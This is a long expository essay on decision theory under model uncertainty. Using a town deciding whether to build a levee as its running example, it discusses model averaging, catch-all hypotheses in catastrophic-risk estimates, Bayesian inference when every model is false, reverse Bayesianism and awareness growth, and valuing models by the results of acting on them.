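*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) says the main objection to averaging when the true model isn't on the list is that it's awkward to give a probability to a model that everyone believes is false. Marinacci quotes an answer from Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, who wrote that the probability of a theory may be a "useful mental intermediary" for judging the probability of some fact. The town cares about floods, so if the weights help it reach a sensible probability of a flood, it doesn't matter that nobody could ever settle a bet on model 2. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* also quotes the statistician Edward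 George, who argued that averaging can approximate models outside the list better than any single model on it. For example, an equal mixture of the town's two models has a flood probability of 4%, which neither model has on its own.

There is a way to make the same case without supposing that any model is true. Clifton (2025), in *Whose expected value?*, was puzzled that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can with its resources, talk about "the" expected value of a project. On the usual Bayesian view, expected values are just somebody's beliefs. Clifton's suggestion is that "the" expected value is the one an ideal version of ourselves would assign, with the same evidence but the ability to reason over a nearly exhaustive and very finely divided set of hypotheses. Write E for our own expectations and E* for the ideal reasoner's, which we don't know.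 For two unknown quantities X and Y, such as the town's welfare with and without a levee, the principle of *Ideal Reflection* is that

E[X] > E[Y] if and only if E[E*[X]] > E[E*[Y]].

We should expect X to be greater than Y exactly when we expect the ideal reasoner's estimate of X to be greater than their estimate of Y. Clifton states the principle as a comparison because people often can't put a number on their expectations. It resembles the law that a Bayesian's current expectation equals the average of the expectations they might have after seeing more evidence. But here the evidence stays fixed, and we are uncertain what an ideal reasoner would conclude from it.

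This lets the town use a model it doesn't believe as a clue to what an ideal reasoner would think. Suppose the mayor has calculated only with model 1, but thinks there is a 40% chance that an ideal reasoner would put the flood probability at 6% and a 60% chance that they would put it at 2%. The mayor's expectation of the ideal probability is 3.6%, so the mayor should favour building, even though the model 1 calculation is against it.

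I find this the most attractive version of the view that doubt about a model is ordinary uncertainty, but it requires a lot of the mayor.

Someone with a few hypotheses arrives at the 40% by estimating what someone with vastly more would conclude. A mayor who is sure that the ideal reasoner would endorse model 1 satisfies the principle by not building. Clifton finds the principle plausible but also has doubts. Defining the ideal reasoner requires specifying how they would arrive at their priors, and there may be no uniquely correct way to do that. If several ideal reasoners would disagree, our own expectations may become so indefinite that we can't tell which act is better.

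### Where the weights come from

Two towns with the same record of three floods can still make different decisions, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine what probabilities they should start with. The town that gave model 2 a 10% probability at the start builds. A town that started at 5% ends up at about 17%, which makes its average flood probability 2.7%, so it doesn't build.

A less obvious difficulty is that a model's posterior probability depends on the priors inside it. Most real models contain an unknown quantity with its own prior, rather than a fixed flood probability such as 2%, so P(D | M) is an average over that prior. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) gives an example in which the unknown quantity is the mean of some measurements and the prior is already almost flat over the range of the data. Making the prior 10 or 100 times wider hardly changes the estimate of the mean, but it cuts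 the model's posterior probability by roughly the same factor, because the wider prior puts most of its probability on values that would have made the data almost impossible. The width of the prior can therefore decide a comparison between models, even though an analyst working with one model could safely ignore it.

### A hypothesis for everything else

The weights on models 1 and 2 add up to 100%, so the probability that both are wrong is zero. The obvious remedy is to add a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of the listed models is right.

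Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied this idea to scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A safety study can supply only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the study's argument A is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the study's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

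A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. To make the chance of a flaw easier to judge, they divide it into the chances that the theory is inadequate, that the model built on it is inadequate, and that the calculations contain a mistake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15.

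Their main case is particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, an influential analysis put the risk of producing dangerous "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. That is the chance of a flawed argument, not of a disaster, since a flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion. The argument did turn out to have a flaw. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. Correcting for this gave them an even lower limit of one in a trillion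 per year.

Ord and colleagues work backwards from an acceptable risk for the Large Hadron Collider. They treat the destruction of the Earth as at least as bad as 6.5 billion deaths. If the most anyone should accept is 1,000 expected deaths, then the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is flawed, must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the argument has only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They stress that these numbers are illustrative and concede that "we really have very little idea" what the chance of disaster given a flaw is. But they think it would be too bold to assume it is below 0.15% without a substantial argument, and they conclude that the safety report should not be the last word on whether the collider is safe.

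But if nobody has any idea of the figure, nobody has grounds for putting it above 0.15% either. The conclusion therefore depends on which side has to justify its position. Ord and colleagues face a similar question about dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way it could, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel out. That is sensible, but the judgment that colliders are unlike pencils doesn't come from the formula. They also write that their method could go wrong only through "a flaw in decision theory itself". The formula is a theorem of probability, but the method also goes wrong when someone puts a wrong number into it.

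Treating rival models as uncertain states helps show where more work would be useful. Adding independent arguments for a conclusion makes it less likely that they all fail. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could make dangerous black holes, because it gave a second and a third argument in case the physics behind the first was wrong.

The levee town can use the formula too. If it has 95% trust in model 1 and q is the flood probability in case model 1 is wrong, building wins only if

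0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × q > 3%,

which means that q must exceed 22%.

The town could estimate q by counting how many other towns flooded among those whose flood models proved wrong. But it would have to decide which towns are similar enough, and the count would probably be too high because towns usually find out that a flood model is wrong when they flood. Or an engineer might reason that if model 1 is wrong, the most likely cause is logging upstream, which would raise the chance of a flood to 30%. That is useful, but it is a third model, so the town still needs a figure for the case where all three are wrong, and somebody has to guess it if neither method provides one.

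The town also needs to know how to update its 5% with experience. A very wet spring should lower its trust in model 1, but to apply Bayes' rule the town needs the probability of a very wet spring given that *none of its models is right*, and it can't get that from an unspecified hypothesis.

Sometimes the town can decide without knowing q. If it has 99% trust in model 1, the total flood probability can't exceed 2.98%, even if a flood is certain whenever model 1 is wrong. The town should therefore not build. The catch-all causes the most trouble when the potential loss is enormous and the listed models make it extremely improbable, as with the colliders.

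### Is an adjusted probability as good as any other?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued on its website that even after you adjust a probability for every doubt you can think of, you shouldn't treat it like a well-founded one. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky, 2014) compares two bets that each pay $100, one if a fair coin lands heads and the other if a business you know very little about goes public. Your best guess for the business is 60%, which you lower to 50% to be conservative. Both bets then have an expected value of $50, but Karnofsky thinks the second estimate is on "shakier ground" and should carry less weight in the decision.

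Karnofsky also warns against a common form of modesty, in which people who doubt their own judgment refuse to give any claim a probability below one in a million. If a charity then claims that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives, they have to credit it with at least 10⁴⁴ expected lives, and so be certain that an implausible charity is overwhelmingly valuable. Their probabilities can also add up to more than one, as they would for two million mutually exclusive claims. Anyone who uses a catch-all runs this risk. Ord and colleagues had good reason to raise a probability of one in a billion, but a general rule of raising tiny probabilities leads to absurd results.

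A Bayesian can reply that if the 50% already includes every doubt, lowering its weight counts the same doubts twice. A third bet that pays $100 if the business does *not* go public would also have a 50% chance of winning. If you would rather bet on the coin than on either outcome for the business, you are acting as if the chances of those two outcomes add up to less than 100%.

The Bayesian can also explain why the cases feel different. If each bet costs $45, each has an expected profit of $5. An hour with the company's accounts might move your probability of success from 50% to either 80% or 20%, with equal chance. If you look first and buy only if the probability rises to 80%, your expected profit is half of $35, or $17.50, so the hour is worth up to $12.50 to you. Studying a fair coin is worth nothing. Hesitating over the business can therefore maximize expected utility, provided there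 is something to learn and time to learn it.

Karnofsky's own remedy is closer to this reply than the objection suggests. He recommends looking at an act through several models and giving less weight to the uncertain ones. Let eᵢ be the act's expected value in model i, and uᵢ the standard deviation of what that value would become if someone improved the model. If these distributions are normal and the errors are uncorrelated, a standard way of combining them gives

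Σ (eᵢ / uᵢ²) / Σ (1 / uᵢ²).

Suppose your second model is your own record as an investor, which suggests that you lose $10 on a typical deal, with an uncertainty of $10. The explicit calculation gives a profit of $5 for both the coin and the business, with an uncertainty of $1 for the coin and $20 for the business. Combining it with your record gives a profit of $4.85 on the coin and a loss of $7 on the business, so it is better to take the coin bet and decline the business.

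Karnofsky presents this as an attempt to approximate ideal Bayesian decision theory. A Bayesian would say that your probability for the business, all things considered, was 38% rather than 50%, because that is the probability implied by a loss of $7 on a $45 ticket. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people's "adjusted" probabilities include everything they know, and Karnofsky is probably right that they often don't. But the remedy needs a figure for how uncertain each model is, and an overconfident investor who wrote $2 instead of $20 would calculate a profit of $4.42 and buy the ticket.

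### When every listed model is false

With enough data, the prior weights used in model averaging lose their influence, so a poor choice of weights matters less. But more data generally can't make up for a list that lacks the true model, as Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*.

Suppose a coin is fair, but an observer considers only two models, in which the chance of heads is 0.3 and 0.8. The observer gives them equal weight and then sees 50 heads in 100 tosses. The odds in favour of 0.3 are now

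(0.3⁵⁰ × 0.7⁵⁰) / (0.8⁵⁰ × 0.2⁵⁰) = (0.21 / 0.16)⁵⁰,

or about 800,000 to 1. The observer is almost certain of a false model, after a run of tosses that would make most people think the coin was fair. The averaged prediction has also got worse. Before the first toss it was 55% heads, and now it is 30%.

The general result goes back to Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. It is usually stated in terms of *relative entropy*, a measure of how far a model Q lies from the true distribution P:

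D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over the possible observations y. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For a fair coin and natural logarithms, it is 0.087 for the model with 0.3 and 0.223 for the model with 0.8. Each toss adds the difference between these figures, 0.136, to the logarithm of the odds on average. After 100 tosses that comes to 13.6, and e to the power 13.6 is about 800,000.

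*The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives a simple form of the theorem for a finite list of models. If every model has a positive prior and a finite relative entropy, and one model is closer to the truth than all the others, then under standard conditions the posterior concentrates on that model as the data accumulate. Berk showed that when several models tie for closest, the posterior may never settle down.

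Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied what happens when two candidate models are equally wrong. They again took a fair coin, but with 0.4 and 0.6 as the candidate models. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior for 0.4 has only a 27% chance of lying between 1% and 99%, and after a million tosses the chance is 0.9%. The observer becomes nearly certain of one false model or the other, depending on luck, although one would hope for a posterior near 50%.

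The problem can persist for a long time even when one model is closer to the truth than the other. When the candidates are 0.42 and 0.6, the first is closer, and its posterior probability will eventually approach 100%. But after 1,000 tosses there is still a 14.8% chance that the worse model has a posterior above 99%. As Yang and Zhu put it, the method "may become overconfident before it becomes reliable". They suspect that this explains why Bayesian analyses of DNA often give an evolutionary tree a probability close to 100%, even when a different set of assumptions gives a conflicting tree from the same data.

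Even the closest model may be the wrong one to decide with. Suppose the river's true flood probability is 3.5%, so the town should build. If the town starts with equal weights on the two models, its average is 4% and it makes the right choice. But the relative entropy is 0.0047 for model 1 and 0.0065 for model 2, so the posterior will eventually settle on model 1, and the town will decide not to build. This would typically take about 600 years, because one observation a year provides so little information. Berk's theorem therefore matters more to people with large datasets, while the arbitrary starting weights are the more pressing problem for the town.

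Statisticians have proposed several repairs. Jewson describes one that raises the likelihood P(D | M) to a power below 1, so that the data count for less. With a power of 0.1, the coin observer's odds fall from 800,000 to 1 to about 3.9 to 1. But after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses the odds are back to 800,000 to 1, so a fixed power only delays the false certainty. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) develops another method, which chooses the model weights that give the best predictions of data held back from the analysis. For the coin, those weights are 60% on 0.3 and 40% on 0.8, which together give heads the correct probability of one half. But the weights are no longer probabilities that either model is correct.

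In *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026) observe that a model can get a high posterior probability "simply because the alternatives are worse". They estimate how much closer to the truth one model is than another, along with the uncertainty in that estimate, and then look for the simplest model within a chosen tolerance of the best. This avoids the false certainty that Yang and Zhu describe when models tie. But they measure the tolerance from the best model on the list, so if that model is far from the truth, the one they select will be too.

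A catch-all hypothesis would help the coin observer if it were definite enough. Suppose the observer had given 1% to the hypothesis that the coin has some other bias, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and had split the rest equally between 0.3 and 0.8. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the probability of that hypothesis would have risen to about 94%. It can rise because "some other bias" is a third model, in which the tosses are independent and the chance of heads never changes. The posterior would be the same if the tosses had alternated between heads and tails, since the order of the tosses makes no difference in any of the three models. The observer would then put the chance of heads on the next toss at about 49%, although anyone who looked at the sequence could guess the next result.

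## When the right possibility is missing from the model

The levee town has been weighing two models of its river. Neither includes the groundwater under the town, which can rise through the cellars and flood the streets while the river stays within its banks. Nobody in the town has thought of this. In the town's table, "flood" means that the river comes over the bank and "no flood" means that the town stays dry, so the table has no place for a groundwater flood.

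Bayes' rule can't add a missing possibility to the table. A state that nobody has thought of has no prior for the rule to update, and treating the missing prior as zero wouldn't help, because zero times anything is zero. The probabilities of the listed states add up to 1 before the evidence comes in, and the rule only redistributes that total among the same states.

This can be worse than learning nothing. Suppose damp patches appear on the cellar walls in March. The town thinks such patches are 10% probable in a year when the river later floods and 0.1% probable in a year with no flood. The probability of a river flood rises from model 1's prior of 2% to 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.00098), or about 67%. The town therefore builds a levee, which does not stop groundwater.

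### Splitting a state and adding one

*Awareness growth* is the philosophers' term for coming to consider a new possibility. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. Suppose you are wondering which film a cinema will show tonight, and you have considered French thrillers, French comedies, German thrillers and German comedies. If you realize that the language might be easy or difficult, each of the four possibilities splits in two, which is *refinement*. If you realize that the film might be a drama, you add French dramas and German dramas to the list, which is *expansion*. The town has to expand its table, whereas Savage's cook only had to refine one.

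People can also be unaware of consequences. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, imagines a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. The planner might not think of a tsunami, or might think of one without distinguishing the directions it could come from. Either is a gap in the planner's states. The planner's list of consequences could have the same two kinds of gap. It might omit contaminated fishing grounds, for example, or include "illness" without distinguishing mild from fatal illness.

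Much of this work builds on a 2013 paper by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. They connect the two kinds of unawareness by defining a state as a complete list of what each act would lead to. With two acts (build a levee or don't) and two consequences (dry or flooded), there are 2² = 4 states. One of them is "dry with a levee, flooded without". Discovering a third consequence, such as poisoned wells, expands the table to 3² = 9 states, five of them new. If the town instead discovers a third act, such as setting up a warning system, this refines the table into 2³ = 8 states, because each of the original four splits in two.

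### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø's rule for revising probabilities is called *reverse Bayesianism*. Write P for the probabilities before awareness grows and P⁺ for those afterwards. For any two mutually exclusive events A and B that the person already had in mind and thought possible,

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Before the damp patches appeared, the town gave a river flood a probability of 0.02 and no flood 0.98. If it now realizes that a groundwater flood is possible and gives it 0.1, the remaining 0.9 is split in the old ratio, with 0.018 for a river flood and 0.882 for no flood. The name fits because ordinary updating would undo the change. If the town later learned there would be no groundwater flood, Bayes' rule would divide both figures by 0.9 and return them to 0.02 and 0.98.

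The rule is attractive because it is conservative. When you learn that something is true, Bayes' rule changes only what the evidence bears on and leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining possibilities unchanged. Hearing about groundwater gives the town no obvious reason to revise how likely it thinks a river flood is relative to a dry year.

But the rule doesn't supply the 0.1, and the decision can depend on it. Suppose the town learns about groundwater after it has seen the damp patches, when its probabilities are 67% for a river flood and 33% for no flood. If it gives a groundwater flood 10% at that point, a river flood still has a probability of about 60%, and the town should build. Suppose instead that the town works out what it would now believe if it had known about groundwater all along. It would have started with 1.8% for a river flood, 88.2% for no flood and 10% for a groundwater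 flood. If damp patches are 90% probable in a year with a groundwater flood, seeing them would have raised the probability of a groundwater flood to 97% and left a river flood at 1.9%, so the town should not build. Both calculations end with a river flood about twice as probable as no flood, so reverse Bayesianism permits either.

Other papers add to the rule or loosen it. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, stress that the rule doesn't fully determine the new probabilities, and add an assumption that restricts them further. When the town discovers the warning system, for example, the rule preserves the relative probabilities of the four old states but doesn't determine how each state's probability is divided between "the warning works" and "it fails". Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalized the original result so that discovering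 a new consequence can also rule out states that the person used to think possible.

### Savage's theorem when awareness changes

Karni and Vierø's framework takes lotteries with known probabilities as given. Dietrich does without them and derives a similar rule from axioms modelled on Savage's. In his framework, an all-knowing observer could list every objective state and outcome. The person deciding sees only groups of them, much like Savage's small-world states, and may miss some altogether. The groups depend on the *context*, which can be a moment in time or how someone presents the problem.

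Dietrich proves that a person satisfies his six axioms exactly when they maximize expected utility in every context and follow three rules as the context changes:

- For consequences that the person conceives of in both contexts, the new utilities equal the old ones multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.
- Events that the person conceives of in both contexts keep their relative probabilities, as in reverse Bayesianism.
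- Enough events, such as the results of coin tosses, have the same probability whenever the person thinks of them. "Enough" means that one can divide all the possibilities into events of this kind that are each as improbable as one likes.

If awareness never changes, this result is Savage's theorem. If awareness can change, the result is less demanding in one respect, because the person needn't have infinitely many states in mind at once. They only have to be *able* to add coin tosses to a table with a few states.

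The rule for utilities allows real changes of mind, not just changes to the arbitrary zero and unit of the scale. One of Dietrich's examples is a person who numbers outcomes from worst to best, so that an outcome's utility depends on how many worse ones they have thought of. Suppose the town does this. When it thinks of lost houses, flooded ground floors and dry streets, it puts flooded ground floors halfway between the other two. When it thinks of lost houses, flooded *cellars* and dry streets, it puts flooded cellars halfway. When it thinks of lost houses, flooded ground floors and flooded cellars, it prefers flooded cellars to flooded ground floors. No single scale fits all three contexts, because the first two together make flooded cellars and flooded ground floors equally good. Yet any two of the contexts satisfy the rule, since they have only two consequences in common.

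The rule for probabilities also allows a person's beliefs to change when an event is redescribed. Someone may think a war between two countries is likely, but find it unlikely after dividing it into an attack by one country and an attack by the other, because neither country seems aggressive. The objective event is the same, but the person conceives of it differently, so the rule doesn't apply. Dietrich describes a stronger rule that would forbid this, but it doesn't follow from the axioms. A person can therefore satisfy all six axioms and still reverse a decision because someone described the options in other words. The theorem also takes the person's awareness in each context as given, so it can't be used to decide whether a table should list "war" or the two attacks.

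### When a new possibility bears on the old ones

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair and aren't just warm friends. Then another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely *relative to* a warm friendship, and this change in the ratio isn't irrational. Nineteenth-century physicists were similarly unaware of special relativity. Once Einstein had introduced the theory and they had accepted it, they changed their relative confidence in whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast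 the observer is moving.

Those examples are expansions, but refinement can have the same effect. Suppose you think tonight's film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. Then it occurs to you that the language might be easy or difficult. You know the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you think the language is 80% likely to be easy. If you also think that 70% of easy films and 30% of difficult ones are thrillers, your probability of a thriller should be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%.

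Steele and Stefánsson consider several defences of the rule. A defender might claim that "they are having an affair" is a different proposition once you have thought of the party, so the old ratio never changed. They find this ad hoc, and it would leave the rule with little bearing on ordinary beliefs. Or the defender might call the film example a correction of sloppy reasoning, since you knew about the owner all along. They reply that you couldn't have drawn the conclusion before it occurred to you that films differ in difficulty.

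A third defence divides the change into two steps. First you notice the new possibility and keep your old ratios, and then you revise them by learning. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step would be an odd, spontaneous kind of learning. This objection seems hasty, because after noticing that films differ in difficulty, you still have to work out what your knowledge of the owner implies. But the defence makes the rule much less useful for making decisions, because the rule would apply only until you have thought the matter through, and you shouldn't decide anything before then.

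A natural fallback is to keep the old probabilities only *on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true*. Physicists could keep their old odds about light on the assumption that Newton's theory is right, while changing their overall odds. Steele and Stefánsson reject this principle too in *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book that develops the same argument. It fails for the film because every film on the new list is still a thriller or a comedy, so one of the old possibilities is certain to be true. It also fails for an example by the philosopher Anna Mahtani.

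Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads, tails and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. You then realize that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. If you keep the ratios of heads to tails and heads to lion, all three stay at 0.5, which leaves no probability for Stonehenge. The sensible response is to keep heads and tails at 0.5 and lower the probability of a lion, perhaps to 0.45. But then the probability of a lion, given that the coin shows heads or a lion, is 0.45 / 0.95, or about 0.47, and the fallback principle requires 0.5.

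The same ambiguity can determine whether the town builds its levee. After weighing both models against the flood record, the town put the yearly chance of a river flood at 3.2%, just enough to justify building. Suppose it now assigns a 10% yearly chance to a groundwater flood, which it expects to do the same damage with or without a levee. If the town keeps the ratio between the probabilities of "river flood" and "dry town" fixed, the chance of a river flood falls to 2.9% and it should not build. If it instead fixes the ratio between "river flood" and "no river flood", the whole 10% comes from the probability of "dry town", the chance of a river flood stays at 3.2%, and it should build. Before the town thought of groundwater, "dry town" and "no river flood" were the same state. Steele and Stefánsson state reverse Bayesianism for basic propositions only, which excludes negations such as "no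 river flood". They accept that what counts as basic depends on the language and think this is harmless, but in this case it determines whether the town should build.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani's cases by dividing awareness growth differently, into two stages. A person first revises what they are aware of and then extends their beliefs to it. We need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second, such as reverse Bayesianism. For the town, the first stage would include deciding which of the two descriptions its old "no flood" corresponds to. The difficulty does seem to lie in that decision, which is a judgment about what the old model meant.

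Another response allows the person to abandon their prior. Schipper (2025) shows that someone with even slight doubts about their prior may not appear to be reverse Bayesian. In his proposal, a person has several priors, with a degree of confidence in each, and uses the one they trust most. When awareness grows, they revise every prior and their confidence in each by reverse Bayesianism, then use whichever prior they now trust most. Suppose the town trusts model 1 slightly more than model 2, and learning about groundwater reverses this. The town then switches to model 2, and the odds of a river flood against a dry year jump from 2:98 to 6:94, although neither model's own odds have changed. This may fairly describe what happens to the suspicious partner. But the person needs a list of alternative priors and a degree of confidence in each, which is a model like any other.

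Steele and Stefánsson keep a restricted version of the rule for cases in which the new possibility has no bearing on how two old ones compare. If you are worried about noisy neighbours and then realize that your landlord might sell the flat, your odds on noisy against quiet neighbours can stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that the restricted version follows logically from its conditions, so it gives no independent guidance. You still have to judge whether the new possibility is relevant to the comparison.

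### Suspecting that something is missing

So far the town had no idea that its table was incomplete. A more cautious town might suspect it has missed something without knowing what. The possibility of such surprises is one of Binmore's reasons for confining expected utility to small worlds, but Steele and Stefánsson think the theory can still be useful.

One proposal is to add a column headed "??" to the decision table. The column stands for a broad class of contingencies that the person has some inkling of and might later be able to spell out, but it needn't cover everything that could happen. The main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it on anything close to the scale needed to combat climate change. A policymaker might prefer it in every event she can list and still reject it because of the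 "??" column.

Suppose she gives the listed events a total probability of 90%, and geoengineering is better by 10 units on average if one of them happens. Rejecting geoengineering maximizes expected utility if it is worse by more than 90 units in the "??" column, since 0.1 × 90 = 0.9 × 10. An observer who knows her probabilities can therefore infer something about her fear of the unknown from her choice. This inference fails if she suspects that *every* listed event is incompletely described, because the suspicion then affects the whole table.

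The table makes caution consistent with expected utility, but she has to fill in the column. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø interpret the value a person puts on an unknown consequence as how much they like being surprised. Steele and Stefánsson think she can do better by using what she knows, such as whether the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies were mostly harmful. This advice is more useful, but she has to decide which technologies geoengineering resembles.

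There are also formal methods for estimating how likely a surprise is. In *Large Worlds*, Huttegger (2017) examines learning procedures that stay open to new concepts. The statistician Sandy Zabell studied predictions about kinds of thing that nobody has yet observed, such as new species. In the simplest rule of this type, the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

θ / (θ + n),

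where n is the number of observations so far and θ reflects how much variety one expects. If the town treats each of the past 50 years as an observation, the chance of a new kind of trouble next year is about 2% if θ is 1 and 9% if θ is 5. The town can therefore give surprises a probability without describing them, and can lower it as uneventful years go by. But it has to choose θ, and the formula doesn't indicate how much damage a surprise would do.

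If you expect to become more aware, you can also check your present beliefs for consistency. Steele and Stefánsson propose *Awareness Reflection*, the principle that if nothing will happen except that you become more aware, your present probability for a proposition should equal the average of the probabilities you expect you might then give it. Suppose you now put sunshine at 50% but are certain that greater awareness would lower this to 40%. You would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is sunny and later sell it back for 40 cents, so you are sure to lose 10 cents. The principle doesn't apply if you expect the experience to interfere with your judgment, as a mind-altering drug might.

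Awareness Reflection allows more than reverse Bayesianism. You might put sunshine and cloud at 40% each, with 20% for some weather you haven't thought of. You might also think that, once you know what that weather is, you are equally likely to put sunshine at 60% and cloud at 20%, or the reverse. The average for each is still 40%, so you satisfy Awareness Reflection, even though you are certain that the ratio of sunshine to cloud will change.

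Suspicion can also justify paying more for flexibility. Suppose the town accepts model 2, so going without a levee is worth −6 and a levee is worth −3 if nothing is wrong with it. The town thinks there is a 20% chance of a drawback it hasn't thought of, which would do 20 units of damage. A permanent levee is then worth −3 − 0.2 × 20 = −7. A removable barrier costs 4 units, but the town could take it down as soon as the drawback came to light, before it did any damage. The town would then face the river unprotected, with an expected loss of 6, so the barrier is worth −4 − 0.2 × 6 = −5.2. The barrier is the best choice, and the town can work this out without knowing what the drawback is.

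If the chance of a drawback were 5%, the permanent levee would be worth −4 and the barrier −4.3, so the barrier would not be worth the extra unit. The town must also guess what kind of flexibility it will need. A removable barrier helps if the problem is with the levee, but if the problem is groundwater, the barrier doesn't help and money in reserve would be more useful. The calculation can't recommend either option if the town hasn't thought of it.

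Formal theories of awareness thus help a person who suspects a gap to decide how much to spend on precautions, but they don't find what is missing. Most of them don't even favour the fuller of two tables. The town obeyed Dietrich's rules when it first noticed the danger from groundwater, and it would obey them just as well if it forgot the danger and its probabilities went back from 1.8% and 88.2% to 2% and 98%. Awareness Reflection does favour greater awareness, because under it you defer to your more aware self, but Steele and Stefánsson assume that this later self is as rational and well informed as you are now. The town can use the principle to prepare for a better table, but somebody still has to look at the damp patches and think of groundwater.

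## Judging a model by the results of acting on it

The town's model leaves out groundwater, and probably other dangers that nobody has thought of, but it may still lead the town to a good decision. Some people therefore treat adopting a model as an act like any other and judge it by its expected results.

### What a false model can be worth

Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, set out a standard way to do this. A model M recommends an act d_M, which is the act with the highest expected utility according to M. The model's worth is the expected utility of that act under the true distribution p*:

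u_M = ∫ u(ω, d_M) p*(ω) dω.

Here ω is the unknown state, and u(ω, d_M) is the utility of taking the recommended act in that state. The model affects the result only through d_M, so two models that recommend the same act are worth the same.

Suppose the river's true flood probability is 6%. A model is then worth −3 if acting on it means building the levee, and −6 if it means not building. Any model with a flood probability above 3% leads to building, so a model with a probability of 40% is worth as much as the true one. A model with a probability of 2.9% is much closer to the truth but is worth 3 units less.

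A model can even be almost perfectly accurate and still lead to the worst act. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proves this for designers who use a model to pick the best of many candidates. Suppose half of 1,000 candidates are worth 1 and the other half are worth 0. The model predicts every value correctly, except that it gives one worthless candidate a value of 1.1. By the usual measure of fit, R², the model accounts for 99.5% of the variation, but a designer who trusts it will pick the worthless candidate. A model can also predict very badly and still lead to the right choice. If two candidates are worth 0 and 1, and a model values them at 0 and 11, the designer will pick the better one.

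*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) found a milder version of this in transport-planning experiments. One method fitted a model together with the decision rule that would use it. This method predicted less accurately than two rival methods but led to better decisions whenever the model had the wrong form.

What a model is worth also depends on the decision. If the levee cost 1 unit instead of 3, the town should build at any flood probability above 1%. Models 1 and 2 would both recommend building, and the dispute between them would not matter. But suppose the town will use one model for many decisions, with levee prices spread evenly between 0 and 100. If the true flood probability is p and the model's is q, the town makes a mistake whenever the price lies between 100p and 100q. Its average loss is

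50 (q − p)²,

so closeness to the truth matters again. The case for ignoring truth is strongest when someone needs a model for one known decision.

*How to Pick a Model if You Must* (Whitmeyer 2026) gives axioms that favor judging models by how well they fit the data rather than by the results of acting on them. A firm has several models of demand and must choose a price. One axiom concerns a firm that can charge only one price and gets no benefit from sales. If only one of two models predicts sales correctly, the firm should believe that one. Valuing models by their results can't justify this, because all models are worth the same to such a firm. Together with seven other axioms and two technical conditions, this axiom leads to a rule called Berk-Nash equilibrium. The firm charges a price that maximizes its expected profit given its beliefs, and it believes only the models that best fit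 sales at the prices it actually charges. Profit therefore doesn't directly affect which models the firm keeps.

This is sensible for a firm that may need its model for other purposes later, but less attractive for the town. If the true flood probability were 3.5%, the town would settle on model 1 and not build, as with model averaging. Valuing the models by their results favours model 2, which is worth −3, compared with −3.5 for model 1.

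### Using data in place of the truth

The town can't calculate u_M, because it doesn't know p*. If it knew p*, it could work out the best act directly and wouldn't need a model.

The agent can't use one of its own models in place of p* either. If it judges the results by a model M, acting on a rival model can never score higher than acting on M, because d_M is by definition the act that does best according to M.

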